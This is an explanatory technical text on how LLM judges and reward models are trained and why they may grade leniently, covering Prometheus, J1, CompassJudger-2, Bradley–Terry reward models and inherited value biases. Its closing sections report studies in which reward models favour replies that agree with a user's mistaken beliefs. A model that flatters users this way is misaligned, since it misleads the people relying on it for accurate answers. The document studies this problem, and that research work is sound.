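| Feedback | The response only restates the original paragraph. It has no playful language or alliteration and would not hold young readers' attention. |
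| Score | 1 |

During training, the model reads the first four parts and learns to produce the last two. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For an input x and a target text with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers the loss

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

by making each token of GPT-4's text more probable given everything before it. The feedback comes before the score, so the score depends on the criticism the judge has just written.

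Written feedback and reference answers both improved the judge's scores substantially. On rubrics not in the training data, the 7B judge's scores correlated at 0.847 with the target scores. Training on scores without feedback reduced this to 0.673, and training without reference answers reduced it to 0.626. Prometheus therefore works best when the user already has an excellent answer to compare with, which is often not the case when grading new work.

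### Signs of strictness

Human raters found Prometheus more critical than GPT-4. Kim and colleagues had nine crowdworkers, in three groups, compare two judges' feedback on 45 responses. The workers preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's 58.6% of the time. They rejected GPT-4's feedback mainly for being general or abstract, and Prometheus's mainly for being too critical. Kim and colleagues suggest that training a model only to evaluate makes it tend to focus on what could be improved.

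This evidence concerns the tone of the feedback, not the scores, so it doesn't show that Prometheus scores less leniently. The main measure of the scores is their Pearson correlation with human scores, which was 0.897 for Prometheus, 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. Correlation doesn't measure leniency, because a judge that always gave one point more than the human would still have a correlation of 1.

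Two of the published examples also show that a judge that writes critical feedback can still get the answer wrong or miss faults in bad work. In the first, a man faces a pole just after sunrise and its shadow falls to his right. The shadow points west, so he is facing south, but ChatGPT answered "east". GPT-4 gave the correct direction in its feedback and scored the answer 3. Prometheus scored it 1 but stated that the man was facing west. In the second example, a C++ program should count how often one word occurs in a file, but it overwrites that word at every step, so it counts all the words. GPT-4 found the error and gave the program a 3. Prometheus called the program correct and efficient and gave it a 5.

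### Other judges of the same generation

Several other groups built judges this way in 2023. PandaLM started from LLaMA, which had only been pretrained, and learned from GPT-3.5's choices between pairs of responses. JudgeLM started from Vicuna, an assistant trained on conversations between users and ChatGPT, and learned from GPT-4's scores for pairs of answers. Auto-J started from Llama-2-Chat and learned from GPT-4's judgments of both pairs and single responses.

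*Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) introduced a successor to Prometheus that can score one response or compare two. According to the model card for *prometheus 7b v2.0*, the developers started from the assistant Mistral-Instruct and trained on the 100,000 pieces of feedback from the first Prometheus plus 200,000 for pairwise comparison. They merged the weights of models trained for scoring and for comparison.

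| Judge | Starting model | Had the starting model been through helpfulness training? | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | LLaMA | No | GPT-3.5's choices |
| JudgeLM | Vicuna | Yes | GPT-4's scores |
| Auto-J | Llama-2-Chat | Yes | GPT-4's judgments |
| Prometheus | Llama-2-Chat | Yes | Target scores for which GPT-4 wrote responses |
| Prometheus 2 | Mistral-Instruct | Yes | As for Prometheus, plus pairwise feedback |

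None of these judges is independent of general assistants. PandaLM comes closest in its weights, but it learned its verdicts from an assistant.

### Starting weights

Kim and colleagues trained four versions of the 7B judge on the same data, each from a different starting model. The table shows how well each version's scores correlate with the target scores on new rubrics, and with GPT-4's scores on Vicuna Bench, a set of 80 general questions answered by other models.

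| Starting model | New rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (pretrained only) | 0.818 | 0.404 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 0.829 | 0.430 |
| Code Llama | 0.761 | 0.470 |

Starting from a model trained to be helpful made the judge slightly better at these tasks, perhaps because such a model already follows instructions. Training on evaluation data mattered far more. Without it, Llama-2-Chat had correlations of only 0.463 and 0.175.

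This experiment came close to directly testing whether an assistant's leniency remains after it is trained as a judge. Two of the judges differ only in whether their starting model had been through helpfulness training. If the one that started from Llama-2-Chat gives higher average scores to the same human-scored responses, some of the assistant's leniency has probably remained after training on 100,000 evaluation examples. Kim and colleagues compared the judges' correlations, which cannot show whether one judge scores higher on average than the other.

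The judge still has some visible traits of its starting model. In its model card for Prometheus, KAIST AI, a department of the Korean university KAIST, tells users to wrap every input in Llama-2-Chat's conversation format and warns of unexpected behavior otherwise.

### Label source

A judge trained on an assistant's verdicts also learns the assistant's mistakes. Suppose the assistant has the same rates as the lenient judge in the earlier example, a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.96 and a true negative rate (TNR) of 0.25, and labels a pool in which half the outputs are good. It accepts 85.5% of the pool, and 44% of the outputs it accepts are bad. Balancing the "accept" and "reject" labels afterwards would not help much, since 44% of the accepted examples would still be bad.

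Prometheus avoids the most direct form of this problem, in which a model judges its own responses and passes too many of them. GPT-4 received each score first and wrote a response to match. When Kim and colleagues later had GPT-4 grade responses made this way, its scores correlated with the target scores at 0.743 for new rubrics, compared with 0.860 for the 13B Prometheus. GPT-4's verdicts therefore differ from the target scores, although the correlations do not show which are more lenient.

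A different weakness of the method is that a response may not match the score it was written to deserve. If a response meant to deserve a 2 is worth a 3, the judge learns to score such work too low. This could happen often, because assistants have learned to write good answers, and it might be one reason for Prometheus's critical tone. If the response is worse than a 2, the judge learns to be lenient. Human scores for a sample of the 100,000 responses would show which error is more common.

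### Score frequencies

A judge can become lenient if its training data contain too many good answers, even when every label is accurate. Suppose a flaw, such as a missing step in an argument, is twice as common in bad answers, appearing in 20% of them and 10% of good ones. If 800 of 1,000 training examples are good, the flaw appears in 80 good answers and 40 bad ones. A judge that has learned these frequencies will accept an answer with the flaw, because most such answers in its training data were good. With 500 good and 500 bad examples, the flaw appears in 50 good answers and 100 bad ones, and the judge will reject the same answer.

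Bayes' rule expresses this as:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is the rate at which the evidence occurs in good answers divided by the rate in bad ones, which here is 1/2. Multiplying it by the prior odds, the ratio of good to bad answers in the training data, gives the posterior odds. If 80% of the training answers are good, the prior odds are 4 to 1 and the posterior odds are 2 to 1, which favours accepting. If 50% are good, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the posterior odds are 1 to 2, which favours rejecting.

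Supervised training pushes a judge towards exactly these odds. Let q be the share of good answers among all training examples that look alike to the model, and p the probability it gives to "good". The average loss on these examples is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

and it is lowest when p = q. The judge learns to state the frequency it has seen. If it always writes the more probable verdict, it accepts every such answer in the first case and none in the second. If it samples its verdict at a temperature of 1, the setting that Kim and colleagues used, it accepts two thirds of them in the first case and one third in the second.

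The mix of good and bad answers in training matters most when the evidence is weak. A flaw that appears in 1% of good answers and 50% of bad ones is strong evidence, so it leads to rejection under both training mixes, where the odds that the answer is good are 8 to 100 or 5 to 250. The worse a grader is at finding errors, the more its verdicts depend on its training mix. The next table applies the equal-variance model to judges that discriminate as well as the one in the earlier example (d′ = 1.08), each using the criterion that minimises errors on its own training mix.

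| Good outputs in training | Criterion c | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | −2.33 | 99.8% | 4% |
| 80% | −1.28 | 97% | 23% |
| 50% | 0 | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| 40% | 0.38 | 57% | 82% |
| 20% | 1.28 | 23% | 97% |

The judge that learned from 80% good outputs has almost the same error rates as the lenient judge in that example.

Prometheus's training data contain equal numbers of each score from 1 to 5, so 40% of the responses pass if a pass means 4 or higher, and only 20% if it means 5. Based on these frequencies alone, a judge trained on the data should lean towards failing responses when the right score is uncertain. This may be another reason Prometheus's feedback is critical, besides the habit of fault-finding that Kim and colleagues suggest. They did not train a version on unbalanced scores, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

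Developers who collect grades for existing outputs usually get an unbalanced mix of scores. For comparison with Prometheus, Kim and colleagues trained another judge on FLASK, a dataset of responses from 15 models scored on 12 general qualities. The FLASK scores were "extremely skewed towards the score of 5", so they cut the 67,500 responses to 30,000 to give all five scores equal weight.

Balancing good and bad outputs across the whole dataset may not be enough. If 80% of the mathematics answers are good and 80% of the essays are bad, the dataset can be balanced overall, but a judge can learn to give mathematics answers high scores and essays low ones. The same applies to any feature it can recognise, including confident wording or the style of a particular model. To prevent this, developers have to balance good and bad outputs within each type.

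### Reinforcement learning on checkable verdicts

Supervised fine-tuning trains a judge to reproduce its teacher's text, and the verdict is only a small part of that text. In a typical Prometheus example, the score is a single token after a paragraph of feedback. Recipes from 2025 and 2026 put more weight on whether the verdict is right, or on the reasons human annotators gave for their own verdicts. The main results for the four recipes below are pairwise accuracies, not TPR and TNR.

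Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained judges without human preference labels. Instead, they built pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. For 5,000 mathematics problems, they paired a correct solution with one that reached the wrong answer. For 17,000 requests from real chats, they had a model alter each request slightly and answer the altered version, then used that answer as the worse response to the original request.

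The judge reads the request and both responses, reasons in text and names the better one. Training uses an algorithm called GRPO. For each pair, the model writes several judgments, each of which earns a reward R of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each reward with the others in its group:

advantage = (R − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

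If six of eight judgments are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right judgment has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. Training makes every token in a judgment more probable if the judgment's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. This reinforces whatever kinds of reasoning lead to right verdicts, since no teacher supplies the reasoning.

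Whitehouse and colleagues started from two Llama assistants, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. PPE Preference tests agreement with human preferences, and PPE Correctness uses pairs of responses to tasks with checkable answers. JudgeBench uses difficult pairs, and the judge has to pick the better response in both orders.

| Test | Llama 8B | J1 8B | Llama 70B | J1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 56.4 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
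| PPE Correctness | 54.7 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 72.9 |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 60.0 |

The judges became better at telling good responses from bad ones. The larger model gained 7.2 points on pairs with checkable answers but only 0.4 on human preferences, where the right verdict is less clear.

However, pairwise training gives a judge no incentive to become stricter. The only frequencies it can learn are how often the first or second response wins, and Whitehouse and colleagues made these equal by showing every pair in both orders. They also trained a version that scores each response separately from 0 to 10, which could be lenient or strict. It earns a reward of 1 if the better response gets the higher score. Scores of 9 and 8 earn as much as scores of 3 and 2, so the reward does not correct a judge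 that scores everything too high by the same amount. The loss of a classic reward model is also unaffected by such a shift. This training did help the 8B judge make finer distinctions. The share of JudgeBench pairs given equal scores fell from 26.9% to 8.0%, and accuracy rose from 46.3% to 57.7%.

A reward for correctly accepting or rejecting single outputs would act on the criterion directly, but GRPO would still have two limits. On a training set with 80% good outputs, a judge that accepts everything gets an average reward of 0.8, so the proportion of good outputs matters as much as in supervised training. If the starting model always accepts a certain kind of bad output, all its judgments in the group receive a reward of 0, so none has an advantage over the others and training does not change how the judge treats that output. An assistant's blind spots could survive this way even when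 every label is correct.

### Filtering a teacher's judgments

*CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) combined imitation of a teacher model with verdicts that could be checked. Zhang and colleagues started from the Qwen2.5 assistants and used the largest, with 72 billion parameters, as the teacher. It analysed the user's request and each response's strengths and weaknesses before giving a verdict. Where the data had known answers or human labels, they kept only the judgments whose verdicts matched. They also replaced older judgments in public datasets, many of them made by ChatGPT, because they suspected errors.

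The judge then learned to reproduce the surviving judgments, with a separate loss on the token that contains the verdict. One version of this loss is:

max(0, γ − log p(right verdict) + log p(wrong verdict))

The loss term for the verdict has no further effect once the log-probability of the right verdict exceeds that of the wrong one by a margin γ. Because this term is weighted separately, hundreds of tokens of reasoning do not drown out the verdict's contribution to training.

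Keeping only correct judgments removes the teacher's errors, but it can also bring back an unbalanced mix. Suppose the teacher judges whether single answers to benchmark questions are correct, with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, and half the answers are right. Of every 100 judgments, 48 correct acceptances and 12.5 correct rejections survive the filter. Acceptances then make up about 79% of the remaining examples, close to the 80% mix in the earlier calculation. A student trained on these examples could become lenient even though every label is correct. A good teacher reduces the imbalance, and developers can remove it by rebalancing the data after filtering or by sampling the teacher until each question has the same number of correct judgments.

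| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | CompassJudger-2 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | CompassJudger-2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgerBenchV2 | 57.1 | 60.5 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| JudgeBench | 23.2 | 63.1 | 59.8 | 65.5 |
| RMB | 69.0 | 73.9 | 75.0 | 73.0 |
| RewardBench | 79.7 | 91.0 | 85.6 | 92.6 |

The smaller judge improved on all four tests, with a very large gain on JudgeBench. The larger one improved on two and got slightly worse on the other two, so a strong assistant may gain little from this kind of training. JudgerBenchV2, which Zhang and colleagues made themselves, also treats the majority verdict of three general assistants as correct, so a judge would lose points for correcting an error those assistants share.

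CompassJudger-2 also remains an assistant by design, because Zhang and colleagues mixed general instruction data into its training to preserve its other abilities. On ArenaHard, a test of chat quality, the 32B judge scored 83.3, compared with 70.2 for its starting model. Two other judges trained from the 7B Qwen assistant without such data lost much of their ability to follow instructions. If helpfulness training does cause leniency, adding more of it could work against the evaluator training, but nobody has tested whether it does.

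### Learning from human critiques

A judge that picks one of two responses will be right half the time by guessing. Training on verdicts alone therefore rewards some judgments whose reasoning is wrong, like Prometheus's rejection of the answer about the shadow. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) measured how often this happens by comparing judges' critiques with human annotators' critiques of the same pairs. Among correct verdicts, the critique missed the annotator's main points in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a dedicated 7B judge. In mathematics, models rarely reached a right answer through invalid reasoning, because there are too many possible wrong answers for guessing to work.

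Their remedy is a bonus for good reasons. A judgment earns:

- −1 if its format is invalid
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but the critique does not match the human one
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the critique matches, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1

GPT-5 mini, a general assistant, decides whether a critique matches the human one. It extracts the core points from both, leaving out minor complaints, and measures the overlap. Wang and colleagues tested this on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. GPT-5 mini agreed with their labels 86% of the time when it compared the critique with the human one, but only 49% when it judged the critique without the human one.

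Few datasets contain human critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict the reward from the request, the two responses and the judge's critique. This model supplied the reward for pairs that had only a verdict. They kept updating it during training because it would otherwise become inaccurate as the judge's critiques changed. After about 70 training steps, two judges, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, began to outperform versions trained on verdicts alone on held-out data. The judges trained with predicted rewards did about as well as those trained with human critiques for every pair.

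This recipe addresses one suspected cause of leniency, that graders miss errors. A judge that is rewarded more for naming the flaw a person found should get better at finding flaws, which would raise its TNR without lowering its TPR. A test on single outputs would show whether the skill carries over from pairs, where one response is known to be worse and the judge only has to identify why.

### Self-distillation from language feedback

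The bonus for good critiques is still a single number for a whole judgment, which may contain hundreds of tokens. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (September 2026), Hong, Yu and colleagues use human explanations to correct the judge token by token. In their data, an annotator explains a preference in one or two sentences, for instance by saying that a response is difficult to read.

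The same model plays two roles. As the student, it sees the request and the two responses and writes a judgment. As the teacher, it reads the student's judgment with the annotator's explanation added to the input, and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. If sₜ is the text before position t and z is the explanation, the loss is the average over all positions of

KL( π(· | sₜ) ‖ π(· | sₜ, z) )

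where π is the model's distribution over the next token and KL measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. Training changes only the student's side. The student thus learns to judge as it would have judged with the explanation in front of it, although it never sees the explanation itself.

The explanation has the most effect where the judge chooses which qualities to assess. Hong and colleagues found that the passages naming and defining those qualities contain 16.7% of the tokens but account for 44.4% of the loss. In one judgment of a story, the student gave "Originality" a probability of 0.83 as the quality to consider, but the annotator had cared about verifiable facts. The teacher spread its probability over alternatives that included correctness and fidelity.

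In other places, the explanation makes the teacher assign almost all the probability to one word. Hong and colleagues suspect that copying these predictions teaches the student to memorise expressions, so they measure how much the explanation reduces the uncertainty at each position and leave out the positions with the largest reductions. This improved accuracy on unfamiliar data. Compared with judges trained by reinforcement learning on verdicts, the self-distilled judges were 2 to 9 percentage points more accurate in subjective categories and about as accurate in objective ones.

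The teacher in this method is the judge itself, which matters for leniency because the judge starts as a Qwen3 assistant. The annotator's explanation is the only new information in the training signal. If it points out a flaw that the assistant would have overlooked or excused, the student learns to take that flaw seriously. Nothing in the training signal corrects habits that the explanation doesn't address, because the teacher shares them with the student. Annotators explaining why one response is better than another also seldom say whether either is good enough to accept.

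## Reward models and what they keep from their starting model

Classic reward models are trained only on comparisons between replies, so they have no built-in pass mark. They can still be lenient in another sense, by giving higher scores to replies that agree with the user. This tendency could come from the starting model or from the preference labels.

### From text to one number

A language model ends in a layer that turns its internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers replace only that layer with a much smaller one that turns the state at the end of a reply into a single number. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, started from the assistant Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct because it worked better in early trials than its pretrained version. The main reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also start from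 a Llama assistant.

The training data are pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the replies, r is the reward model's score, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If people preferred y₁, the loss for the pair is

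−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

If both replies have the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred reply leads by 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. If it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences.

### The free offset

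Suppose the reward model adds an amount C(x) to every score, where C may differ between prompts but not between replies to the same prompt. The difference between two replies is then

[r(x, y₁) + C(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + C(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Each pair's loss is therefore unchanged, so the data cannot determine C(x). Training pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down with equal force, so it does not directly raise or lower their average.

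The next table shows scores that a reward model could give to replies to two prompts.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Good reply | 4 | −1 |
| Bad reply | 2 | −3 |

The model ranks both pairs correctly and with equal confidence. But with a pass mark of 0, both replies to prompt A pass and both replies to prompt B fail. No single pass mark separates the good replies from the bad ones.

Differences in offset between prompts therefore reduce discrimination in pointwise grading as well as shifting the criterion. For example, a grader might have a d′ of 1.08 when all the replies answer one prompt. If offsets vary across prompts as much as scores vary among equally good replies, its d′ across prompts falls to about 0.76, and its accuracy with a neutral threshold falls from 70.5% to about 65%. The grader still picks the better of two replies to the same prompt 78% of the time, so a pairwise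 benchmark would not reveal the problem.

NVIDIA warns in the model card for *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward* that a higher score means a better reply only when both replies answer the same prompt.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, removed the free offset so that they could combine scores from several reward models. They added a small penalty on the square of r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂), which pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero. This makes different models' scores comparable but does not create a pass mark, because the scores for two terrible replies would be centred on zero just as those for two excellent replies would.

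Comparisons between replies to different prompts would help more, because they would put all prompts on a common scale and leave only one constant, shared by every prompt, undetermined. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends them for another reason: such replies tend to differ more in quality, so they are easier to label correctly. Users would still have to choose a pass mark, ideally with labelled examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies, and that choice would determine how lenient the grader is.

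### Training on ratings

Some reward models learn from absolute ratings instead. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had people rate each reply from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful) and trained a model to minimise the squared error:

(r(x, y) − rating)²

This loss does penalise leniency. If the scores are right on average, adding a constant c to all of them raises the average loss by c². The scores also have a meaning, so a user can, for example, accept only replies that score at least 3. However, the model learns the raters' standard, including any leniency in it.

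A reward model trained on ratings can rank replies at least as well as one trained on preferences. Wang and colleagues collected both for the same replies and tested models trained on each with RewardBench, a benchmark of reply pairs in which one is known to be better. The best model trained on ratings alone scored 93.0. Training on preferences gave 91.5 with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and 92.7 with a version that gives strong preferences more weight. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used the same data with many more starting models and found ratings better by a large margin, though the margin was much smaller for the stronger models.

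Preferences contain some information that ratings lack. When two replies had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. But the pairwise format discards information about whether the replies are acceptable. Annotators could answer that neither reply was valid, and Wang and colleagues left those answers out of the training data because such answers do not identify a better reply.

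The most accurate model in the study used both kinds of data. It started from the model trained on ratings, continued with the weighted Bradley–Terry loss, and scored 94.1 after a final step that extrapolated the change in weights. The rewards it assigned on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to about 2.7, so it no longer used its original 0–4 scale. A developer who wants both accurate rankings and a meaningful pass mark would have to keep the ratings in the loss throughout training, or recalibrate afterwards.

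### Values inherited from the starting model

The starting model can also influence which reply a reward model prefers when the preference data don't settle it. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, differing only in random seed, and trained five reward models from each copy. For each task and size, the 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on data like their training data. But when one of them picked the best of several new replies, reward models from other pretrained copies scored that reply much lower than those from the same copy did. Differences caused by the pretraining seed alone can therefore persist after reward training.

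Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for differences between reward models that had a recognisable meaning. They studied ten leading open reward models, six based on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2. Each model scored many one-word answers to 54 prompts, which were variants of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and of the same question about the worst thing. For each prompt, they compared how the models ranked the answers, because the free offset cannot affect rankings.

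They sorted the words with dictionaries that psychologists had built and validated. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom", and communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers to the positive questions than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative questions.

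The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Both families had more words of communion than of agency among their ten highest-scoring words, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models, which had on average five words of communion and none of agency, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama-based models.

The models also differed on a second dictionary, of moral terms. On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative questions. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so the scores may partly reflect a general tendency to rank certain words highly, whatever the question.

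Christian and colleagues then compared the probabilities that the language models themselves, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, gave to 82 nouns as answers to the same prompts. The same split between agency and communion appeared in both the assistant versions and the versions that had only been pretrained. Helpfulness training therefore did not create the difference, and starting from a pretrained model instead of an assistant would not avoid it.

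They also compared assistants by treating the difference between two language models as a reward model. Under the usual theory of preference training, a model π₂ is what training π₁ would produce with the reward

r(x, y) = c(x) + β log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x))

where β is a scaling factor and c(x) is again a free offset. Very improbable words can produce large ratios by accident, so Christian and colleagues weighted each log ratio by the word's average probability under the two models. For the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama assistants, with sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The difference generally grew with size.

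The ten public reward models differ in more than their starting models, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same preference data, settings and Bradley–Terry loss for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps, and then stopped narrowing without ever closing.

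They repeated the experiment with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a different dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but more data reduced the gap. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5 3B, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did, the gap did not narrow during training and remained with the largest dataset.

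The gap can also persist with far more data. Another group trained Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models on more than 630,000 pairs, and the models still differed strikingly. The group's design keeps the original output layer and penalises changes that would damage the model's ability to write text. This may also protect the starting model's values, but Christian and colleagues did not test it separately. In their own runs, they trained only LoRA adapters, so updating all the weights might remove more of what the reward models inherit.

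This study measures reward models' values. Its scores don't measure whether a reward model is lenient enough to accept bad work, because no answer to "What is the greatest thing ever?" is correct. A comparison between model families would also miss any leniency that all of them share.

Leniency might be easier to remove than these values. Preference data contain many comparisons between right and wrong answers but probably few between "love" and "freedom", so training on them corrects the starting model more directly on accuracy. The starting model's habits are most likely to survive where the labels give little guidance. A habit of agreeing with mistaken users could survive for this reason, or the labels could encourage it.

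### How labels could reward agreement

The idea that preference labels encourage sycophancy goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023). According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer replies matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues work out when such preferences produce a reward model that favours agreement over correctness.

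Their argument concerns prompts that express a false belief. For example, a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. The argument has three premises:

1. Some possible replies agree with the false belief and others correct it.
2. When people compare an agreeing reply with a correcting one, their choices favour agreement on average, measured in log-odds.
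3. The reward model reproduces the probabilities of people's choices exactly.

It follows that agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Let y₁ be an agreeing reply, y₀ a correcting one, and P the probability that people prefer y₁. If the Bradley–Terry model reproduces P, then

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Averaging both sides over all such pairs gives

average reward for agreement − average reward for correction = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

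On average, the learned reward is higher for agreement exactly when the right-hand side is positive. The free offset cancels because both replies answer the same prompt. If people prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons for every pair, the reward for agreement is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

A majority preference for agreement is not enough. Suppose 90% of the agreeing replies are polite and plausible, and the other 10% are absurd:

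| Agreeing reply | Share of agreeing replies | Preferred to the correction | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 90% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Absurd | 10% | 1% | −4.60 |
| Average | | 54% | −0.09 |

People prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average reward for agreement is slightly lower than for correction because the absurd replies win only 1% of comparisons. If the absurd replies won 5%, the average would be about +0.07 and agreement would earn the higher reward.

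For a grader, however, the average can be misleading. In both versions of the example, the plausible wrong reply scores 0.41 higher than the correction, so the reward model ranks the two incorrectly. The average is mainly useful for predicting what happens when developers train another model lightly against the reward. The results of stronger training depend more on the highest-scoring replies.

The third premise is an idealisation, since it assumes unlimited data and human choices that fit the Bradley–Terry model. Shapira and colleagues show that a version of the result survives if the reward model's probabilities are only approximately right. If all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the reward model's average error on these pairs is ε, the reward still favours agreement whenever

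average log-odds > ε / (δ(1 − δ))

With average log-odds of 0.41 and δ = 0.1, the theory guarantees a reward for agreement only if the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points. Such a reward is still possible when the error is larger.

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often three open reward models, of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, score agreement above factual correction. For each prompt with a user's mistaken belief or unjustified objection, they had an assistant write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, with similar results for all three models.

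Some of that preference may be for style. The instruction to agree could have made replies more encouraging or less hedged, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. The three reward models are also small and old by current standards.

### Whether people's labels favour agreement

The evidence for the second premise, which is about people, is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* tested the premise on three datasets of human preferences. A general assistant rated how strongly each reply validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved that validation. Each figure in the next table is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating reply minus the percentage in which they preferred the less validating one.

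| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two replies were most often equally validating. Where they differed, people preferred the more validating one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference is harmless, since people should prefer a reply that confirms a valid claim. But voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing replies from different models, also strongly favoured replies that validated invalid moral claims.

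The difference may depend on who provides the labels. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because that person may share the mistaken belief. The Chatbot Arena result fits this, since users of the site vote on replies to their own prompts. But the datasets also differ in prompts, replies and instructions, so the comparison does not test the conjecture.

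Correct labels could also teach a reward model to favour agreement. If most users in the training data make valid claims, the better reply will usually agree with them. A reward model could then learn to reward agreement itself, even when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* raises this possibility but does not train a reward model on the data. The theory of Shapira and colleagues does not cover this error, because a reward model that reproduced every preference exactly would not make it. Developers could reduce the risk by including many examples in which the user is wrong and the preferred reply corrects them.

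Like fine-tuned judges, reward models can pick up an assistant's preferences from its labels. Wang and colleagues compared their best reward model with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose training data include judgments by GPT-4. The two models' accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points on test pairs labelled by people, but the Skywork model was 10.8 to 19.2 points more accurate on pairs labelled by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Skywork model had learned to predict GPT-4's judgments.

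### Agreement with a mistaken user

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured agreement with the user in five reward models. They used questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and checked whether the model scored that answer highest.

| Reward model | Chose the user's wrong answer | Chose the user's right answer |
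|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

All five often favoured a wrong answer that they would have ranked below the correct one without the suggestion. A grader that does this scores bad work more leniently when it matches what the user already believes.

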